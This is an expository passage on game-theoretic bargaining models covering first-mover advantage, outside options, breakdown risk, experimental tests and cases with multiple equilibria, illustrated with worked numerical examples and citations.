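When player 1 makes every offer and there is no last round, player 2 would always accept slightly less now than she expects to get in the next round. If she discounts later coins at all, her share therefore falls to zero.

Player 1 takes everything even if he is less patient, since the argument does not depend on his own δ. Binmore and colleagues set such games aside because they give one side all the bargaining power, which fits poorly with the usual idea of bargaining.

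The argument requires a pie that the players can divide finely. If they can only divide it into whole coins and δ is 0.9, there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 always offers 10 coins and player 2 refuses anything less. She loses nothing by refusing 9, because 10 coins in the next round are worth 9 now, and player 1 cannot offer an amount between 9 and 10.

*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) examines another assumption, that the proposer perfectly remembers the bargaining so far. If a forgetful proposer can offer any share and his plan does not depend on earlier offers, he still offers nothing and the responder accepts at once. When the players are patient and his offers may depend on the history, agreement may be delayed because he opens with a low offer, the responder refuses, and he then chooses at random between repeating it and making a better one.

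### A coin toss before every round

Players can also toss a fair coin before each round to decide who proposes. In *Repeated bargaining*, Rachmilevitch (2017) credits Binmore with first studying this rule, in 1987. When both players have the same δ, the division is the same as in the version with a deadline. The chosen proposer keeps 1 − δ/2, or 55 of 100 coins when δ is 0.9.

Winning the toss is therefore worth 1 − δ, or 10 coins, nearly twice the advantage under alternating offers. The advantage is larger because a player who refuses an offer here has only an even chance of making the next one, while under alternating offers that player is certain to make it. The proposer keeps the full saving from settling now, and the two players have equal expected shares of the later savings.

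If the coin is biased, so that player 1 proposes with probability p in each round, his expected share is p. When p is 0.7, he gets 73 coins if he wins the first toss and 63 if he loses it, an average of 70. As offers become more frequent, the 10-coin gap from going first shrinks towards zero, but his average stays at 70 because he is still more likely to propose in each round.

The rule for choosing proposers also matters when more than two players must all agree. Ray compares two rules in equilibria with stationary strategies. If three players have a δ of 0.9 and the first to refuse makes the next offer, the proposer gets 35.7 coins and the others 32.1 each. If chance picks each proposer, the division is 40, 30 and 30. (Majority voting would favour the proposer further, since he could leave one of the others out.)

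### Any fixed order of proposers

Any order of proposers that both players know from the start leads to a single equilibrium division, and Mao gives a formula for it. When the players have the same discount factor δ, the rule for games with a deadline still holds, so each player gets the total value that would be lost if their own proposals were refused. Shaked and Sutton had already suggested this interpretation for alternating offers.

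Suppose player 1 makes two offers for every one that player 2 makes, and δ is 0.9. Refusals would destroy 10 coins in round 1, 9 in round 2, 8.1 in round 3 and so on. Player 1 collects the first two of every three amounts, which add up to 70.1 coins, and player 2 gets the other 29.9. As the rounds get shorter, player 1's share approaches two thirds.

If the players differ in patience, only the responder's patience matters during a run of offers by the same player. Suppose the discount factors are 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, and they are dividing 140 coins. If player 2 has to wait two rounds for her turn, she discounts by 0.8² = 0.64. The indifference equations become x = 1 − 0.64y and y = 1 − 0.9x, and player 1 keeps 118.9 coins instead of 100. An extra turn always raises a player's share, unless it comes in the final run of offers, where that player would take everything left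 anyway.

Mao also asks whether someone who sets the order of offers can bring about any division. They can if δ1 + δ2 is at least 1. Suppose both discount factors are 0.5, so that successive refusals would destroy 50 coins, then 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on. If player 1 makes the offers in rounds 1 and 3 and player 2 makes all the others, player 1 gets 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 coins. Every other share is also the sum of some selection of amounts in this sequence.

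If both discount factors are 0.4, the first refusal would destroy 60 coins, more than all the later refusals combined. Whoever starts gets at least 60, so no order can produce an equal split. In general, when δ1 + δ2 is below 1, the divisions that some order can produce are so scattered that a division picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. A slight fall in patience that takes the sum below 1 can therefore leave the organiser with almost no control over the division.

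Mao's results assume constant discount factors below 1, a perfectly divisible pie and an order of moves that does not depend on chance or on what the players do.

### Bidding for the first move

The players can remove the first-mover advantage by giving whoever moves second part of the pie as compensation. *Equilibrium analysis of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (Li, 2015) proposes a procedure in which player 1 begins by offering player 2 a part w of the pie for the right to make the first offer. If she accepts, she takes w and he makes the first offer on the remaining 1 − w. If she declines, he takes w and she makes the first offer on the rest.

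Call the first-mover advantage A. Player 2 accepts if w is at least as large as the advantage on what remains, A(1 − w). A higher bid than necessary wastes player 1's money. If he bids less, she declines, and he would then have done better with a higher bid, because he is the one who receives it. His best bid makes her indifferent, which gives

w = A/(1 + A) = (1 − δ1)(1 − δ2) / (2 − δ1 − δ2).

Player 1 gets (1 − δ2)/(2 − δ1 − δ2) and player 2 gets (1 − δ1)/(2 − δ1 − δ2), whoever makes the first offer. For 140 coins and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bid is 9.3 coins. Player 1 gets 93.3 in total, between the 90 and 100 he would get without bidding. His expected share would be the same if a fair coin chose the proposer in every round, but with bidding he gets it for certain.

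Two equally patient players split the pie equally under this bidding procedure, which removes the effect of the order of moves but not the effect of patience. Li assumes that bidding takes no time and that the players know each other's discount factors, which they need to work out what to bid.

Binmore and colleagues describe a different auction, which Hervé Moulin published in 1984. Each player announces a probability, and the player who announces the higher one proposes first. If the other player refuses, she makes a counter-proposal. If the first player accepts it, a lottery carries it out with the higher announced probability. Both get nothing if he rejects it or the lottery fails.

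Suppose player 1 wins with 0.7. If player 2 refuses his first offer, she has a 70 per cent chance of getting all 100 coins, because she could demand everything and he would accept, since he would get nothing either way. He therefore has to offer her 70 at the start. A higher winning number leaves the winner with fewer coins, so if both players care only about their average winnings, both announce 0.5 and the division is equal. Binmore and colleagues doubt that an auction for "fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

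### Cheap commitments favour the second mover

Schelling's buyer gained by binding himself before the seller could respond. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) gives both players that opportunity in every round. Before each offer, they simultaneously and publicly commit to minimum shares. The proposer cannot ask for less than his minimum, and the responder cannot accept less than hers. Commitments lapse at the end of the round, as when two companies send agents with new instructions to each meeting. Each commitment has a small cost that rises with the share it protects.

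The proposer does not commit, because he can make the same proposal without committing and avoid the cost. The responder knows this, so she commits to the largest share he would give her rather than wait. If there is only one round, she commits to the whole pie and gets it, the reverse of the outcome in the ultimatum game.

With many rounds and a negligible cost of committing, the first proposer gets a share of δ/(1 + δ) and the responder gets 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, player 1 could get 52.6 coins as the responder in round 2, which are worth 47.4 to him in round 1. Player 2 therefore commits to 52.6, and he offers her that. The first-mover advantage is now minus 5.3 coins. If the players could commit only in round 1, player 1 would expect 47.4 coins in round 2, worth 42.6 in round 1, so player 2 could commit to 57.4.

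This reversal requires both players to know, before they commit, who will propose, since a player with any chance of being the responder has a reason to commit too. It also requires that the cost per unit committed be below 1 − δ and that an indifferent player accept. Miettinen and Perea solve games with a limited number of rounds and find the result as that number grows. They assume a common δ for simplicity and state that the analysis extends to players who differ in patience and commitment costs.

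How long the commitments last matters most. If they can outlast the round, both players may try to force a concession by binding themselves. Miettinen and Perea contrast their result with earlier models by Tore Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which the commitments are incompatible and agreement waits until one fails. When commitments lapse at the end of the round, nothing is lost to delay, though committing still lowers the responder's payoff.

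### A pricing mechanism

The last procedure applies when the parties must choose among several alternatives and can pay each other. *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) introduces a mechanism in which player 1 sets a price for each alternative, and the prices must add up to zero. Player 2 then picks an alternative and pays player 1 its price, or receives money if the price is negative.

Suppose Sophia and Victoria have inherited a firm. The example comes from *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026), but the values that follow are added here.

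| Alternative | Worth to Sophia | Worth to Victoria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Merge | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Keep | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Victoria's average is 40. Sophia sets prices of −40, 10 and 30, which leave Victoria with 40 whatever she picks. Victoria is then willing to choose the merger, which is best for Sophia and gives her 70. If Victoria set the prices, Sophia would get her average, 50, and Victoria would get 60. Going first is therefore worth 20 to either sister.

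Funaki and colleagues designed a version that removes the first mover's advantage by letting the second player reject the prices. If Victoria rejects them, she can keep the firm, her favourite alternative, and pay nothing. That guarantees her 70, so Sophia has to pay her 20 to choose the merger and is left with 40. If the sisters changed places, Sophia would get 90 and Victoria 20. Each sister now gets 50 more by going second, a larger advantage than the first mover had before. Funaki and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage passes to the second mover.

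They offer two remedies. The first is to draw the order at random, which gives Sophia 65 and Victoria 45 on average, but the result still depends on the draw. In the second, each sister names the compensation she wants for going first. The one who asks for less goes first and receives that amount from the other. In equilibrium both ask for 25, so Sophia gets 65 whether she goes first (40 + 25) or second (90 − 25), and Victoria gets 45.

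All these results assume that the sisters know each other's values, can make payments of any size, and value an extra dollar the same however much money they have. The advantage of moving first here depends on what the second player can secure without the first player's consent. Delay plays no part, so making the moves faster would not reduce the advantage.

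## Adding outside options and the risk of breakdown

A seller who is haggling with one buyer may know of a second buyer next door. How much the second buyer helps the seller depends on what would bring the two of them together. Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways in which players can fail to agree:

- A player chooses to leave and takes an outside option. The seller walks out and goes next door.
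- Chance ends the talks in a breakdown. The first buyer's employer suddenly sends him abroad, so the seller has to turn to the second.
- The players refuse each other for ever, which is an impasse.

The Nash bargaining solution measures the players' gains relative to what they get during an impasse or after a breakdown. An outside option only sets a minimum on a player's payoff.

### When an outside option matters

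In the ultimatum game, an outside option always affects the division. If player 2 can take 30 coins elsewhere instead of accepting, player 1 has to offer her 30, whereas he would otherwise offer nothing.

When offers alternate without a deadline, player 2 can already expect something if she refuses. Suppose that after refusing she can also leave, which gives her a share s of the pie and player 1 nothing, and that s loses value at the same rate as the pie. She can now leave at once or wait a round and make her own offer, so her acceptance threshold is the larger of the two values. The indifference equations become

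x = 1 − max(s, δ2·y) and y = 1 − δ1·x.

If s is smaller than her share without the option, waiting is still better than leaving, and the equations have the same solution as before. If s is larger, player 1 has to offer her exactly s.

Suppose two players are dividing 100 coins and both have a discount factor δ of 0.99. Without an outside option, player 1 keeps 50.25 coins and player 2 gets 49.75. An outside option worth 30 coins to player 2 does not change this split. She could threaten to leave unless player 1 offered her 55, but the threat is not credible, because continuing to bargain is worth 49.75 to her and leaving is worth only 30.

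If player 2 has an outside option of 60, player 1 offers her 60 and keeps 40. She cannot get more, because he makes his offer before she can leave. If she refused 60 and proposed in round 2, she would have to give him 39.6 and could keep 60.4, which is worth only 59.8 in round 1.

Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, explains why a small outside option doesn't strengthen a player's position in later rounds. If she would leave for 30 coins two rounds from now, she would do better to leave for 30 now. She therefore only has to compare leaving with what she would get if nobody ever left.

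This result is the outside-option principle. Some experimenters call it "deal me out", a name that Navarro and Veszteg (2020) use in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*.

The value at which an outside option starts to matter depends on the players' patience. Suppose player 1 discounts at 10 per cent a year, player 2 discounts at 20 per cent and offers are frequent. Without an outside option, player 2 gets a third of the coins, so an option worth 40 coins would raise her share to 40. Player 1 would gain nothing from an option worth 60, because player 1 already gets two thirds.

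### Splitting the difference

Economists have often treated outside options differently, using them as the reference point of the Nash bargaining solution, so that each player gets the value of their own option plus half of what remains. Binmore and colleagues note that this is common in models of wage negotiations. The table compares the two rules for 100 coins and two equally patient players who exchange offers quickly, when only player 2 has an outside option.

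| Player 2's option | Her share under the outside-option principle | Her share if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 45 | 50 | 72.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 | 95 |

The two rules also differ in how much her share grows when her outside option improves. Splitting the difference adds 5 coins to her share whether the option rises from 30 to 40 or from 60 to 70. Under the outside option principle, the first increase adds nothing and the second adds 10 coins.

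### Two options, and options that change

One player's outside option can make the other's matter. Suppose δ is 0.99 and player 1, who proposes first, can get 60 coins elsewhere, but only after refusing an offer. In round 2, player 2 would have to offer him 60 and could keep 40. That is worth 39.6 to her in round 1, so he offers 39.6 and keeps 60.4. If she can get 39.8 elsewhere, which wouldn't affect the division if he had no outside option, he has to offer her 39.8.

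Cunyat reports a result by Rubio for options whose value varies over time. Such an option affects the division if, in at least one round when its owner responds, it is worth more than the owner would get in that round without it. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and player 2's option is worthless until round 3, when a rival will offer her 80 coins. She would get 80 in that round, leaving player 1 with 20. In round 2 he would accept 18, so she could keep 82, which is worth 73.8 in round 1. Player 1 therefore offers her 73.8 at the start, even though her option is still worthless then.

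The principle also fails if the resource shrinks while the option keeps its value, a case Cunyat credits to Dalmazzo. Suppose two traders who don't mind waiting are dividing 100 kilos of fruit, a tenth of which spoils each round, and player 2 can always get the equivalent of 30 fresh kilos elsewhere. By round 13 only 28 kilos are left, so she would take the option. Working back from there gives her 62 kilos in round 1, compared with 47 without the option.

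Compte and Jehiel studied a game in which any offer raises the other player's outside option, which is what that player would get by leaving. A generous opening offer would give its recipient a reason to leave at once, so the players begin with offers they don't expect the other to accept.

### Where breakdown payoffs enter

After a breakdown, a player receives the fallback payment whether or not it is better than continuing to bargain. Even a small payment therefore raises the value of refusing. Suppose neither player minds waiting, each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk of breakdown, and a breakdown would leave player 1 with 40 of 100 coins and player 2 with nothing. If player 1 keeps x when he proposes, refusing player 2's offer gives him a 90 per cent chance of x and a 10 per cent chance of 40, so she has to offer him 0.9x + 4.

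Suppose two players take turns proposing how to divide 100, and each rejection carries a 10 per cent risk of breakdown, in which case player 1 gets 40 and player 2 gets nothing. Let x be the amount player 1 keeps when he proposes. In her round, player 2 offers him 0.9x + 4, which is what he can expect if he refuses, and keeps 96 − 0.9x. A 90 per cent chance of that is worth 86.4 − 0.81x to her in round 1, so player 1 offers her this amount. He keeps the rest, so x = 13.6 + 0.81x, which gives x ≈ 71.6. Osborne shows that as the risk per round approaches zero, the division approaches "split the difference", where each player gets their breakdown payment plus half of what is left, here 70 to 30. That rule is therefore correct for payments that follow a breakdown, provided the players don't mind waiting.

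If they do mind, the payment counts for less because it would arrive later. Binmore and colleagues place the reference point at what each player would get if both refused everything until the talks broke down. With breakdowns at a rate λ, a payment of b and a discount rate of r, this is worth

q = b × λ / (λ + r).

Suppose λ and r are both 10 per cent a year, and the payments are again 40 and 0. Player 1's reference point is 20, and player 2's is 0. They divide the remaining 80 coins equally, so player 1 gets 60 and player 2 40. An outside option of 40 would leave the division at 50 to 50.

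If λ is only 1 per cent a year, player 1 gets 51.8 coins, because a breakdown is too unlikely to help him much. If λ is 90 per cent, he gets 68, and he never gets more than 70.

When the players' discount rates differ, they divide the remainder in proportion to their weights, 1/(λ + r1) and 1/(λ + r2). Suppose player 1 discounts at 10 per cent, player 2 discounts at 20 per cent, λ is 10 per cent, and only player 2 would receive 40 after a breakdown. Her reference point is 40 × 10/30 = 13.3. The weights are in the ratio 3 to 2, so she also gets two fifths of the other 86.7 coins, or 34.7. Her total is 48, compared with 40 if a breakdown left her with nothing.

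The reference point for dividing the resource is what the players receive while they are still bargaining. Suppose a firm and its workers can produce 1,000 coins a week together. During a strike, the workers get 200 a week from a strike fund and the firm earns 100 a week by selling its inventory. If the two sides are equally patient, the workers get 200 plus half of the remaining 700, or 550. Jobs elsewhere that pay 500 don't change this, but jobs that pay 600 would raise the wage to 600.

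Other negotiations can be solved in the same order, by finding the reference point and the division that follows from it, then checking whether either player could get more by leaving. In the example that gave 60 and 40 coins, an outside option of 30 for player 2 would not change the division, but one of 45 would raise her share to 45. If both players could get more by leaving, they would not reach an agreement.

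Binmore and colleagues find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different bargaining model, reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

### Experiments with outside options

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the strategic prediction, under which an outside option is irrelevant unless its owner would otherwise leave, against the conventional rule of splitting the difference. Participants alternated offers, and only a player who had just received an offer could leave. The experimenters assigned the outside options at random. The strategic prediction performed well compared with splitting the difference.

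Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, repeated the test with more extreme outside options. In this part of their study, 136 students in Oslo bargained over 80 units of experimental money, and each had an outside option worth 20 or 60 units. The pie and the options shrank by 10 per cent after each round. Only the responder could leave, and the proposer then got nothing. Some groups received their options at random, while in others the students who did better at a ten-minute decoding task got the larger ones.

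The table gives the responder's average share of the pie in per cent, including games in which the responder left. The predictions apply the outside-option principle to both players' options.

| Responder's option | Proposer's option | Predicted share | Share, random options | Share, earned options | Responder left (random / earned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 11.1 / 12.5 |
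| 20 | 60 | 25.0 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 6.5 / 30.4 |
| 60 | 20 | 75.0 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 46.8 / 57.6 |
| 60 | 60 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 33.3 / 39.8 |

Responders with a large option got much more than those with a small one, and Brekke and colleagues conclude that the principle is strongly present in the data. The averages are close to the prediction in three of the four rows, but this is partly because many responders left. When a responder with an option of 60 reached an agreement with a proposer who had 20, the responder's average share was 63 to 66 per cent, less than the responder would have got by leaving.

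The results in the second row fit the prediction badly. If the responder refused, she would have to offer the proposer 75 per cent of the pie in round 2. The 25 per cent she kept would be worth only 22.5 per cent in round 1, so she should settle for her outside option. Responders in fact got 42 to 52 per cent. The proposers seem to have gained little from an option that they could use only a round later.

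These matches also do little to distinguish the two rules. When the options are 20 and 60, they add up to the whole pie, so both splitting the difference and the principle give each player their option. When both options are 20, splitting the difference predicts 50 per cent and the principle predicts 47.4 per cent.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, gave both players an outside option worth a third of the pie. In theory, the first proposer should keep 52.6 per cent, and proposers kept an average of 53 per cent when responders accepted immediately. But 16 to 18 per cent of responders left immediately, which should not happen if both players care only about money.

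Their experiment also shows that a small outside option can matter when players are unsure whom they are facing. In some groups, a quarter of a participant's opponents were computer players that always demanded 70 per cent. Without outside options, 45 per cent of people opened with the same demand, which a responder could mistake for a computer's. With the options, only 13 per cent did. A responder who believed that the demand was final would take the outside option, worth a third of the pie, instead of accepting 30 per cent.

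The result least favourable to the theory comes from Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), which varied the discount factor, the outside options, the chance of termination and the first mover in one design. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the two sides often ended up with less between them than they could have had. People who had nothing to fall back on asked for more than the theory said they should, and players who did have an outside option seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two games when the theory predicted a larger difference.

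### When a player may leave

The outside option principle assumes that a player can leave only after refusing an offer. The proposer then always has a last chance to keep the other player at the table, and need only match the value of the option to do so. Binmore and colleagues think this captures traditional face-to-face bargaining. They contrast it with markets in which people make binding deals quickly by telephone, where a caller can name a price and hang up if the answer is no.

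A player who can leave after the other refuses her offer can turn that offer into an ultimatum. In a game by Shaked that Cunyat describes, player 2 can leave only after player 1 refuses her offer. Suppose there are 100 coins, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and her outside option is worth 85. In round 2 she demands all the coins. If player 1 refuses, she would leave, because staying would get her at most 100 coins two rounds later, which are worth 81. He therefore accepts her demand and gets nothing. In round 1, the prospect of getting 100 coins in the next round is worth 90 to her, so he has to offer her 90. If she could leave only after refusing an offer herself, she would get 85.

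An outside option worth less than 42.6 has no effect, because player 2 can get 47.4 by staying one more round. If the option is worth between 42.6 and 81, the game has several equilibria, and leaving is worthwhile for her only if she expects that player 1 would not believe the same threat later.

Cunyat shows that if both players can leave after any refusal, even outside options worth nothing can change the division. A proposer who expects the other player to take everything in the next round loses nothing by threatening to leave now. In *Opting Out*, Sloof (2005) compared this arrangement experimentally with one in which only the responder could leave. The theory predicts that the first proposer gets significantly more when both can leave, and the results supported this with some qualification.

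## Checking whether the answer is unique

Alternating offers lead to a single division when two players know each other's preferences, can divide the pie finely and lose something by waiting. If a negotiation differs from this in one of the following ways, it can have many subgame-perfect equilibria:

- Three or more people must agree, or a majority of them must.
- The smallest unit of money is large compared with the cost of a round's delay.
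- The players choose actions while they disagree, such as whether to strike.
- A player can leave after the other refuses an offer.
- The players make their offers simultaneously.
- Delay costs both players the same flat fee, as in an earlier example.

Several equilibria can also delay an agreement, as they did with equal fees, because the players can switch between equilibria depending on what a player has just done.

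### Three players who must all agree

Binmore and colleagues describe a three-player example by Shaked. Player 1 proposes a division of 100 coins. Player 2 accepts or refuses it, and if she accepts, player 3 has the same choice. After any refusal, the next player in rotation makes a proposal. If the common discount factor δ is at least one half, every division can be the outcome of an immediate agreement.

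Suppose δ is 0.9 and everyone expects 100 coins to be divided 10, 10 and 80 among players 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 instead proposes 34, 33 and 33. Whenever a proposer asks for more than the expected share, the other two get less than 100 coins between them, so at least one of them gets less than 50. Under the players' strategies, one such player, here player 2, gets all 100 coins next round if she refuses. Those coins are worth 90 to her today, so she refuses the 33.

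In round 2 she asks for everything. The others accept, because a refusal would only lead to more proposals that give them nothing. Player 1 therefore does better to propose 10, 10 and 80 at the start. The same rule applies to anyone who later asks for more than the new plan allows, so the punishment is credible too.

With two players this doesn't work, because the proposer has only one person to win over. Even if player 2 expected all 100 coins in the next round, she would accept slightly more than 90 now, so player 1 could always keep almost 10. With three players he would have to offer slightly more than 90 coins to each of the other two, which is impossible with only 100 coins. If δ were 0.4, he could offer each of them just over 40 and keep almost 20, so no equilibrium could leave him with less than 20.

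With more players, uniqueness fails at lower values of δ. Ray describes a similar scheme, which he credits to Herrero and Shaked, that supports multiple equilibria among n players whenever δ is above 1/(n − 1). With six players, a δ of 0.21 is enough.

The same threats can delay an agreement. Suppose the three players expect to refuse every proposal in round 1 and split the coins equally in round 2, which wastes a tenth of the value. If player 1 proposed the equal split in round 1, under these strategies player 2 would get all the coins in round 2, so she would refuse and player 1 would get nothing.

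Shaked's game has only one stationary equilibrium, in which the players divide the coins in the ratio 1 : δ : δ². A responder who refuses an offer moves up one place in the order but has to wait a round, so each place is worth δ times the place above it. If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 36.9 coins, the next proposer 33.2 and the last 29.9.

### Majority voting

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a legislature whose members divide a fixed budget among their districts. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the others vote on it. If a majority rejects it, a proposer is again chosen at random.

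Suppose there are three members, each equally likely to propose. In the stationary equilibrium, each expects a third of the budget on average if the vote fails, which is worth δ/3 today. The proposer needs only one other vote, so he offers δ/3 to one of the others, chosen at random, offers nothing to the third and keeps 1 − δ/3. With 100 coins and a δ of 0.9, the division is 70, 30 and 0. If all three had to agree, it would be 40, 30 and 30.

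With n members, the proposer keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/2n, which is always more than half. His share falls from 70 coins to 55.4 as the legislature grows from 3 members to 101. Squintani says in a lecture on the model that the proposer's advantage increases with the number of legislators. This is also correct, because the payment to each member he pays falls by more than his own share does, so his lead over each of them grows from 40 coins to 54.6.

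A member who is more likely to propose can end up with less. Suppose there are only two rounds, and the three members have chances of 40, 30 and 30 per cent of being picked to propose in each. The member with the 40 per cent chance expects more from round 2 than the others do, so a proposer would have to offer him more for his vote, and the other two make their offers to each other instead. With a δ of 0.9, he gets 29.2 coins on average and the others get 35.4 each.

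When the number of rounds is unlimited and strategies can depend on past play, any division can again be an equilibrium outcome if the number of members, n, is at least five and δ is below 1 but above (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), according to the class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016). That threshold is 0.875 for five members and 0.515 for 101. If a member proposes something other than the expected division, a majority votes it down. The next proposer then offers that majority something they prefer and gives the member who deviated nothing. A proposer who fails to do this is punished in the same way.

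These results assume a closed rule, under which members vote on each proposal as it stands. Under an open rule, another randomly chosen member can either call a vote or propose an amendment. A member whom the proposal leaves out will amend it, so bargaining continues until a member who benefits from the current proposal is chosen. Delay is therefore possible even in a stationary equilibrium with full information. To make delay less likely, the proposer may offer shares to more members than a majority requires. Britz and Gersbach (2026) reanalysed this case in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found that delays tend to be longer, and divisions less equal, than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

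### Coarse money

With a finely divisible pie, a player cannot credibly refuse an offer slightly below what the next round would bring. With whole cents, "slightly below" means at least one cent less. If the player expects x cents in the next round, refusing x − 1 cents now is credible as long as

δx > x − 1, or (1 − δ)x < 1.

The condition is hardest to meet when x is the whole amount. For a dollar, this gives the threshold of δ = 0.99 mentioned earlier, above which both players can insist on any division.

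In general, every division of an amount A can be an equilibrium outcome if the smallest unit of money is worth more than (1 − δ)A. *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit* calculates the largest amount for which this holds when the unit is one cent and both players discount at 10 per cent a year.

| Time between offers | Every division is possible up to |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $36.50 |
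| 1 hour | $876 |
| 1 minute | $52,576 |

With the same figures, if two people are dividing $1 million and make one offer a day, a player's best and worst equilibrium payoffs differ by at most about $36.50. If they make an offer every minute, those payoffs could differ by more than $50,000.

Delay is also possible in equilibrium when the unit is this coarse. Each proposer asks for everything, and the other player refuses, until some chosen round. A player who makes a reasonable offer too early gets nothing from then on, because the other player can refuse the offer and expect the whole amount one round later.

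A deadline removes most of these equilibria but doesn't bring back the usual division. If δ is above 0.99 and the players are dividing a dollar, the player who makes the last offer can keep at least 99 cents in that round. The other player can therefore expect at most one cent in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the last proposer gets almost the whole dollar however distant the deadline is.

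The paper on the smallest money unit calls Rubinstein's model an unbalanced idealization because it includes one tiny influence, the interest lost between offers, but ignores an opposing one, the smallest unit of money. A minute's interest on $50,000 is about one cent. Binmore and colleagues reply that whether the answer is unique depends on whether players measure money or discount factors more finely. They think people usually measure money more finely, which would keep the answer unique. The first paper grants that such tiny amounts would probably not affect real bargainers.

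### Strikes and other choices during disagreement

In the models so far, players who disagree just wait, but a union that refuses an offer must also decide whether its members will work that week. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1989) shows that several periods of strikes can come before an agreement even when both sides are rational and fully informed. Haller and Holden studied a similar model, which *On equilibrium payoffs in wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time* (Ozkardas and Rusinowska, 2014) describes and extends to players whose patience changes over time.

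Suppose a firm and its workers produce 100 coins a week, of which the old contract pays the workers 40. Both sides have a discount factor δ of 0.9, and they take turns proposing a permanent new wage. After each refusal, the union either strikes, so that neither side gets anything that week, or lets its members work at the old wage.

In one equilibrium, the union never strikes and the wage stays at 40. The firm has no reason to offer more, and a strike would gain the union nothing.

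In another equilibrium, the union strikes whenever the firm refuses its offer, but keeps working when the union refuses the firm's offer. Let x be the wage that the union proposes and y the wage that the firm proposes. Refusing y gives the workers 40 for a week and x afterwards, so y = 4 + 0.9x. Refusing x gives the firm nothing for a week and 100 − y afterwards, so 100 − x = 0.9(100 − y). The solution is x = 71.6 and y = 68.4. Striking after every refusal would bring the union a wage of only 52.6, because the workers would also lose their pay when the union turned down the firm's offers.

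The threat to strike is credible because, if the union failed to carry it out, both sides would switch to the equilibrium with a wage of 40. Striking costs a week's pay but leads to a wage of 68.4, which is worth an average of 61.6 a week. If the old wage were above 81 coins, the union would lose more by striking than it could gain, and the old wage would be the only equilibrium wage.

The two equilibria can support another in which a strike actually happens. Suppose the union demands all 100 coins in week 1, the firm refuses, the union strikes, and in week 2 they agree on 60 for the union. Averaged over all weeks, the union gets 54 and the firm 36. Both would do better by agreeing on 57 immediately, but if the union proposed that, the firm would expect no more strikes and refuse anything above 40. If the firm offered less than 60 in week 2, the union would hold out for 68.4.

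The wage of 71.6 is an equilibrium because the union is no more patient than the firm. Ozkardas and Rusinowska credit Bolt with showing in 1995 that the strategies fail if the union is more patient. The firm would then rather make offers that the union will refuse, because each refusal gives the firm another week at the old wage. Houba and Wen found in *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* that when the two sides differ in patience, delay can be better for both than many immediate agreements. For example, a low wage now and a higher one later may suit an impatient firm and a patient union.

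*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) generalized this by letting the players play any game after each refusal. Suppose two firms are negotiating a merger that would earn 100 coins a week. Every week until they agree, each firm decides whether to compete. If neither competes, each earns 40. If both compete, neither earns anything. If only one competes, it earns 60 and the other loses 20.

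Each firm always earns more by competing, so there is an equilibrium in which both compete after every refusal. With a δ of 0.9, the first proposer then gets the usual 52.6. In another equilibrium, whenever firm 2 refuses an offer, firm 1 holds back and firm 2 competes. Firm 1 loses 20 coins by holding back, and firm 2 repays this loss through a better offer the following week. Firm 2 is still 40 coins ahead, so it loses less by refusing, and firm 1's opening share falls to 31.6. If firm 2 didn't repay the loss, the firms would return to the first equilibrium.

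Now suppose a firm competing alone earns 90 and the other loses 110. Firm 2 can no longer afford to compensate firm 1 for holding back, and the game has only one equilibrium.

Busch and Wen also show that there would be only one equilibrium payoff if the players had to follow a fixed schedule of actions during the disagreement. A union bound to strike every second week, for example, could not use strikes to reward or punish the firm. The extra equilibria arise because each player can react to what the other does.

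### Leaving after the other's refusal

Shaked's game with an outside option has several equilibria when player 2 can leave only after player 1 refuses her offer. Suppose the option is worth 60 of 100 coins to her and δ is 0.9.

If player 1 believes that player 2 would leave, he has to offer her 90 in round 1, as he did when her option was worth 85. Her threat to leave is credible if staying would convince him that she was bluffing, because he would then offer her 66.7 coins in round 3. Those coins are worth 60 in round 2, no more than she would get by leaving.

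If he does not believe her threat, he offers 66.7 coins from the start. He can't offer less, because both players would then switch to the equilibrium in which her threat works, and she would refuse. Her share can be anything from 66.7 to 90 coins, depending on what the players expect of each other.

### Simultaneous offers

Suppose both players write down a claim at the same time. If the claims fit within the 100 coins, each player gets what they claimed, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any pair of claims that adds up to 100, such as 70 and 30, is an equilibrium. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out any of them, because neither player sees the other's claim before choosing.

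In 1953, Nash proposed a way to choose among these equilibria. Suppose the players are slightly unsure how many coins there are. A player who raises a claim gains a little if there are still enough coins for both claims, but gets nothing if there are not. The player who claims 70 has more to lose than the one who claims 30, so if the risk is low enough for the first to keep claiming 70, the second does better by claiming more than 30. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria that can lead to agreement approach the Nash bargaining solution, which is 50 coins each.

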